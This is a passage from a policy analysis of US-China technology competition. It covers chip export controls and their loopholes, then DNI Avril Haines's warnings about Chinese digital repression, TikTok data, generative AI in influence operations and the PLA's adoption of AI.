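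The obvious objection was that DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, had released a powerful model that January. Toner replied that the company had trained it on American chips imported during a gap in the rules in 2023. Gregory Allen of CSIS had explained the gap to another House panel a month earlier. Export Compliance Daily reported in *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025) that the October 2022 rules barred sales to China of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip. Officials did not foresee that Nvidia would quickly design the H800, a slightly weaker version that it could legally sell there. Chinese companies bought large numbers of H800s before officials closed the gap in October 2023.

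In another example Allen gave, Washington signalled in July 2024 that it would restrict high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, but didn't do so until December. The delay gave Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, time to build what he called a "multi-year stockpile".

These accounts weaken the claim that DeepSeek proved the controls useless, because the company had benefited from a badly drafted rule. But defenders of the controls could explain away almost any Chinese success by pointing to a loophole or a stockpile. A fairer test will come as the stockpiles age. If the controls work, Chinese developers should then find it harder to keep up, unless Chinese factories can supply them with chips.

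Opponents of the controls, including Chinese state media, argue that those factories are improving because of American pressure. In January 2024 Global Times cited Huawei's Mate 60 phones as proof that Chinese companies could make breakthroughs despite sanctions, and noted heavy spending by a state chip fund. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, cites industry analysts who placed the design and features of the Mate 60 Pro within 18 to 24 months of its rivals. ITIF still found China behind in most areas of chip design and manufacturing.

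SCSP's *Semiconductors* (2025) concluded that the United States remained ahead and that export controls were a strength, although enforcement problems had limited them. It also found that Beijing was investing "massive resources" in removing American technology from its supply chain. Since 2022 China has treated its technical progress in chips as a state secret, so outsiders now know less about whether that investment is working.

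The controls have probably made advanced computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, while guaranteeing Chinese toolmakers and chip designers customers who might otherwise have bought American products. The evidence for the first effect is stronger. China struggles with cutting-edge production directly because it lacks certain machines, whereas Beijing wanted self-reliance well before 2022 and would have paid for much of it anyway. The case for the controls therefore depends heavily on timing. A delay of a few years is worth a great deal if AI advances quickly during it, but much less if China builds a complete chip industry that Washington can no longer restrict.

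Toner's praise was conditional on Washington keeping the controls in place and enforcing them, but Washington has since loosened them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H800, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. Allowing these sales weakens the argument for delay.

Trump has also used tariffs to bring manufacturing to the United States. In January 2026 he imposed a 25 per cent duty on a narrow group of advanced chips. According to *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*, published by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for tariffs, Taiwanese companies could win exemptions by investing in the United States, as TSMC has done. Witnesses at the hearing agreed that export restrictions were a temporary and partial measure, and that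 Washington also needed trade and investment policies.

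## AI in surveillance, influence operations and the military

Haines talked about digital repression much more often than about AI, and she did not always distinguish between them. Digital repression is a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor, intimidate or manipulate people. AI helps with some of this, such as picking out a face in a crowd, but a government doesn't need AI to block a website or shut down the internet.

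### Digital repression and its export

In March 2023 Haines told senators that China was "expanding influence operations, including through the export of digital repression technologies". The phrase came at the end of a long list of Chinese activities, and she gave no examples. Later in the statement she predicted that foreign states' malicious use of digital technology would become "more pervasive, automated, targeted, and complex" over the next few years.

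Haines made the full argument at the Carnegie Endowment on 24 April, in *Digital Authoritarianism* (2023). She said the early internet had helped civil society and the press in many countries, but some authoritarian governments distrusted it from the start. The Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010, then persuaded them that a connected public could bring them down. They tried to contain the flow of information, and later turned the same technology against political debate. Many also believed that the United States was using the internet to undermine them. When her host, Dan Baer, asked whether governments or citizens were winning, Haines said the advantage had shifted towards the authoritarians.

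Haines called China "the global leader in digital repression". It was better than Russia at censorship and surveillance, partly because it had started earlier. Moscow relied more on laws, licences and disinformation. China also had an advantage in exporting face recognition. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy it from China than from other countries, and more likely to do so during political unrest. Chinese companies often offered lower prices to governments that were poorly equipped to regulate or even operate what they bought. She did not think Beijing was behind every sale. A leader could look at the Chinese or Russian model, buy the tools and decide how to apply them.

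Haines cited at least 187 internet shutdowns in 35 countries in 2022 and journalists' estimate that the commercial spyware industry was worth about $12 billion. These figures have little to do with Chinese AI, because shutdowns don't require AI and companies in many countries sell spyware. They support her claim that repression was spreading, but they don't show how much China contributed.

In its written report of February 2024, the U.S. Intelligence Community connected surveillance to AI more directly. It wrote that China was pursuing AI for mass surveillance and smart cities, and that Chinese firms were "already world leaders" in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance technologies. It also expected governments to use generative AI for transnational repression, the pursuit of critics who live abroad. Ten months earlier, Haines had called China the world's leading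 perpetrator of transnational repression, often by digital means. The Intelligence Community was more careful, writing that China was "probably" the top perpetrator of the physical kind, which includes abductions and threats to relatives.

### A camera network with two uses

Haines said that China's smart cities combine basic public services, such as traffic safety, with "the projection of authoritarian control". Suppose a city outside China buys such a system. Cameras at road junctions film the traffic, and software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with a stored list. Most residents would probably approve if the list contained missing children and hit-and-run suspects. But an official could add people who attended a protest, and the system would find them too without any new equipment.

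The presence of Chinese cameras doesn't prove that a government is repressing anyone. An investigator would have to learn whose faces are on the watchlist, who can add to it, how long the city keeps the footage, and whether a court can inspect any of this.

Baer raised the benefits of exported technology, pointing out that digital public infrastructure had brought banking to hundreds of millions of people in India. Haines agreed that this was a difficulty. She said that smart cities were coming anyway, and that governments could license exports on condition that buyers report how they use the technology. Engineers could also design systems to make abuse harder, for example with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. She said she was glad that the intelligence agencies were not responsible for solving the problem.

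Showing a threat to the United States, and not only to the people being filmed, takes more evidence. The clearest evidence would show that Chinese agencies had obtained footage or location records and used them to follow American officials or find dissidents living in America. Haines noted that Chinese law gives the government access to companies' information, and she said that China "may" use such access for transnational repression, but the law alone doesn't prove that the government has demanded any data.

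Haines's best example of harm inside the United States was a criminal case from the previous week, in which the Justice Department charged Chinese police officers with using thousands of fake social media accounts to spread propaganda and harass dissidents living in America. If the charges are true, the threat to people in the United States is clear, though the case did not involve exported cameras.

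Haines also made the indirect argument that these exports help authoritarians prevail and make it harder to strengthen democracy abroad. The link between unrest and purchases shows that frightened governments want these systems, but not that the cameras kept them in power or that they would have gone without if China had refused to sell. Researchers would need to compare similar governments with and without the systems and see what happened to protest and elections afterwards. In their 2024 report, the agencies also argued that Chinese surveillance exports increase the threat of aggressive cyber operations against the United States. Proving this would take a case in which Chinese operators had used exported equipment to get into an American network.

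### TikTok and foreign data

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fireside Chat with DNI Haines at the Reagan National Defense Forum* (2022) records her best-known remark on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. On 3 December 2022, Andrea Mitchell of NBC News asked whether parents should be worried about their children using it. Haines said she was probably not the best person to ask, since she had no children, but "I think you should be".

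In the rest of her answer, Haines said she found it "extraordinary" how far China, among others, was developing frameworks for collecting foreign data. China could use the data to target audiences for information campaigns, or keep it for later. She was also struck by how much information Americans made public, and by how much more others could obtain "through commercial means". If she was right, banning TikTok would close only one of several routes to Americans' data.

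AI makes bulk data (records on very large numbers of people) more useful. Haines (2023), in *DNI Haines, Summit for Democracy, Opening Remarks*, said that AI-backed analytic tools and the abundance of data in democracies were together making exploitation "too easy" for "actors at all levels". A list of a billion phone locations is almost worthless to a person reading it line by line, but software can sort it by phone and identify one that is at a certain house at night and at an air base during the day. It can then match that phone to a name in a leaked customer file. Language models can read the owner's posts and messages in any language. Old data can also gain value, because a spy agency that could learn little from a file in 2022 can run better software on it four years later.

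AI searches for intelligence officers can flag far more ordinary people than officers, because officers are so rare. Suppose a program searches records on a million people, 100 of whom are intelligence officers, and is right about 99 per cent of the officers and 99 per cent of everyone else. It would find 99 officers but also wrongly flag about 10,000 other people, so only about one flagged person in a hundred would be an officer. A spy agency would have to check the results by other means, but a repressive government might not bother, since frightening the wrong people also discourages dissent.

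Haines never publicly presented proof that Beijing had taken American users' data from TikTok. In April 2023 she told Baer that her analysts looked at what data a platform could collect, who had access to it and how someone might misuse it. When he asked whether the agencies had recommended a ban, she mentioned only the president's order covering government workspaces. GigaLaw's *U.S. Director of National Intelligence Says TikTok Could Influence Elections* reports her answer when a House committee asked whether China's ruling party would use the app to influence the 2024 elections: "We cannot rule out that the CCP would use it." This is a weak claim, because analysts can rarely rule out such a possibility.

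The agencies' written report that year was a little more concrete. The agencies wrote that TikTok accounts run by a Chinese propaganda arm had reportedly targeted candidates from both American parties during the 2022 midterm elections. But propagandists can open accounts on any platform. Secretly changing what TikTok recommends or taking its users' data would be a much stronger reason to single out the app.

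CSIS's *U.S. Digital Privacy Troubles Do Not Start or End with TikTok* found no clear evidence that the Chinese government had yet tried to obtain or weaponise American users' data. It added that independent researchers had not verified many of TikTok's stated security practices. Open Terms Archive's *The USA national security framing of platform governance* defends Washington's concern, arguing that security policy has to consider future exposure. It cites an October 2025 memo on TikTok's expanded data collection in Europe, Britain and Switzerland, which included precise location and activity in the app's built-in browser. Those changes do not directly apply to American users, and they do not show whether TikTok passes data to Beijing. The case against TikTok is mainly about what China could do with it. That may justify keeping the app off senior military officers' phones, but a nationwide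 ban needs a stronger justification.

### American agencies and bought data

American agencies also use AI and buy data about people from commercial brokers, so Haines's warnings can sound hypocritical. In April 2023, Baer asked her whether the speech might be "thrown back" at the United States. She did not deny the resemblance and said that intelligence agencies spy, but that in a democracy they must do it within "a very robust legal framework", be as open as possible about mistakes and answer for them. She also wanted people to discuss the worry that digital repression was creeping into the American system.

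Haines gave her most specific reply at the CFR event in December 2024, when Michael Froman asked how an agency that works in secret can build public trust. Her example was commercially available information, which is data that anyone, including a government, can buy. The agencies' use of it was "very controversial" when she took office. They wrote a framework with principles and a process for acquiring, sharing and using such data, published it on her office's website, and began reporting to Congress. The work took more than two years. Haines said "not everybody's happy" with the result, but critics could now point to the rule they disliked and explain why.

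This is a real difference from China, where critics cannot expect the security services to publish their rules and debate them. But it is less reassuring as protection, because readers of the framework can see what the agencies have promised and cannot check the classified work it covers. They must trust Congress and internal watchdogs to do that. The framework also governs only purchases by American agencies. The same brokers may sell the same records to someone acting for a foreign government, which was part of Haines's complaint about American openness.

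### Generative AI in influence operations

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort by a state to shape opinion or politics in another country. In March 2024 Haines told senators that people running such operations "no longer need to master a language to create potentially believable false content". She considered the threat especially potent because more than 60 elections were due worldwide that year.

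A propaganda office in Beijing or St Petersburg used to need writers who could pass for Americans, and clumsy English often gave them away. A language model writes fluently and can produce a hundred versions of one story in a minute. This helps with what Haines called "information laundering" at the Summit for Democracy, in which proxies and fake personas spread variations of the same narrative until ordinary people pass it on.

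Even fluent text needs an audience willing to believe it. In CSIS's *Global Security Forum 2024* (2024), Haines described how the United States had tried to expose Russia's pretexts for invading Ukraine. The effort worked fairly well in Europe but failed in Africa and South America, where many people already believed that NATO had provoked the war. Better translation would hardly have helped, because the message contradicted that belief. A Chinese operator who writes excellent English but understands American voters poorly faces the same difficulty.

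At that event, on 24 April 2024, Haines compared Russia and China. She called the Russians "quite sophisticated" in using new technologies, including generative AI, and said that their use of commercial firms made operations harder to trace. She said Chinese operations had similar themes but put more effort into promoting China and the Communist Party. They were "not quite as sophisticated", she said, in their use of generative AI "or other things like that, but". She was then interrupted, and the transcript does not include the rest of the sentence.

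The written assessment of February 2024 did not rank China and Russia. The U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that China was showing "a higher degree of sophistication" than before, including experiments with generative AI. On Russia the report was inconsistent. Its section on influence operations said only that Moscow's operatives "may use" generative AI, while its section on technology said Russia was already making deepfakes (convincing fake video, images or audio) and developing the ability to fool experts. Haines's ranking fits the technology section better, but she gave it in conversation and did not finish the sentence.

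Her office's election updates partly support her view. At the CFR event after the vote, Haines said that every update had named Russia as the most persistent and active threat, and she also put Iran, but not China, in the top tier. However, a country's level of activity does not show how good its tools are, and Beijing may simply have wanted less from the election. In February the analysts had expected only that it might try to influence the vote "at some level".

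By late 2026 her comparison was more than two years old. Anyone can now download a capable open-weight model, including Chinese and Russian propaganda offices, so any remaining Russian advantage is more likely to come from experience. Haines noted that Russia had run information operations against the United States for decades. In 2023 she described Beijing's growing use of fake personas to exploit American divisions as a move "closer to Moscow's playbook".

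### The People's Liberation Army

Armed forces use AI to recognise targets in images, guide missiles, steer uncrewed vehicles and sort information for commanders. In her March 2024 statement, Haines expected the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to bring in better equipment, "deploy new technologies" and improve at joint operations, above all around Taiwan and in the western Pacific, but she did not mention AI in that passage. In joint operations, ships, aircraft, missile units and ground troops act together. AI could help them pass information quickly, which they depend on because each force sees only part of the battle.

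The 2024 written assessment was more explicit. It described the PLA as developing and deploying technology to process information "at scale and machine speed", and as speeding up its adoption of command systems that would show officers the whole situation and help them make decisions. The PLA was also "researching" AI for missile guidance, target detection and identification, and autonomous systems, though research can last for years and produce nothing.

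In March 2025, Arab News' *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say* reported that US intelligence agencies saw "steady but uneven" progress in the capabilities China could use to capture Taiwan. Tulsi Gabbard, by then the DNI, said China was fielding systems including hypersonic weapons, stealth aircraft and advanced submarines. All of these may contain some AI, but she did not describe them as containing it.

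| Capability | Status | Stated link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic weapons, stealth aircraft, advanced submarines | China was fielding them in March 2025 (Arab News) | None |
| Command information systems | The PLA was introducing them faster in early 2024 (U.S. Intelligence Community) | Help with decisions, AI not named |
| Missile guidance, target recognition, autonomous systems | Research in early 2024 (U.S. Intelligence Community) | Named as uses of AI |
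| "Intelligent weapons platforms" | A goal in early 2024 (U.S. Intelligence Community) | Named as a use of AI |

China's strength in surveillance may help it turn AI research into weapons faster. Software for finding a face in a crowd and a ship in a satellite photograph works on much the same principles, and the agencies already ranked Chinese firms as leaders in image recognition. But finding ships requires different training data, and a ship's crew, unlike most pedestrians, will try to avoid detection.

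Equipment is also a poor guide to how an army will fight. In February 2023, Haines admitted that American analysts had misjudged Russia's military performance in Ukraine (Haines, 2023, *A Conference on Today's Competitive Geopolitical Landscape*). Moscow had planned for a short war and told too few people for the normal coordination to happen. She concluded that analysts must study both a military's equipment and its ability to carry out a particular mission. The agencies wrote in 2024 that the PLA lacked recent experience of war, which probably weakened both its effectiveness and its leaders' willingness to start one. They added that corruption worried those leaders.

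In 2023 the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that Beijing was working to field by 2027 a military designed to deter U.S. intervention in a crisis over Taiwan. That year is a target for military capability, though people often treat it as a date for an invasion. Haines said at Columbia University that China still preferred to take the island peacefully but was probably growing more pessimistic about it, and wanted to be able to take it by force despite American intervention. An important question for her analysts was when Chinese leaders would believe they could do that, whatever Washington thought. AI could therefore affect the decision even if it worked badly in battle, for instance if a command system that had performed well in exercises made Xi and his generals too confident.
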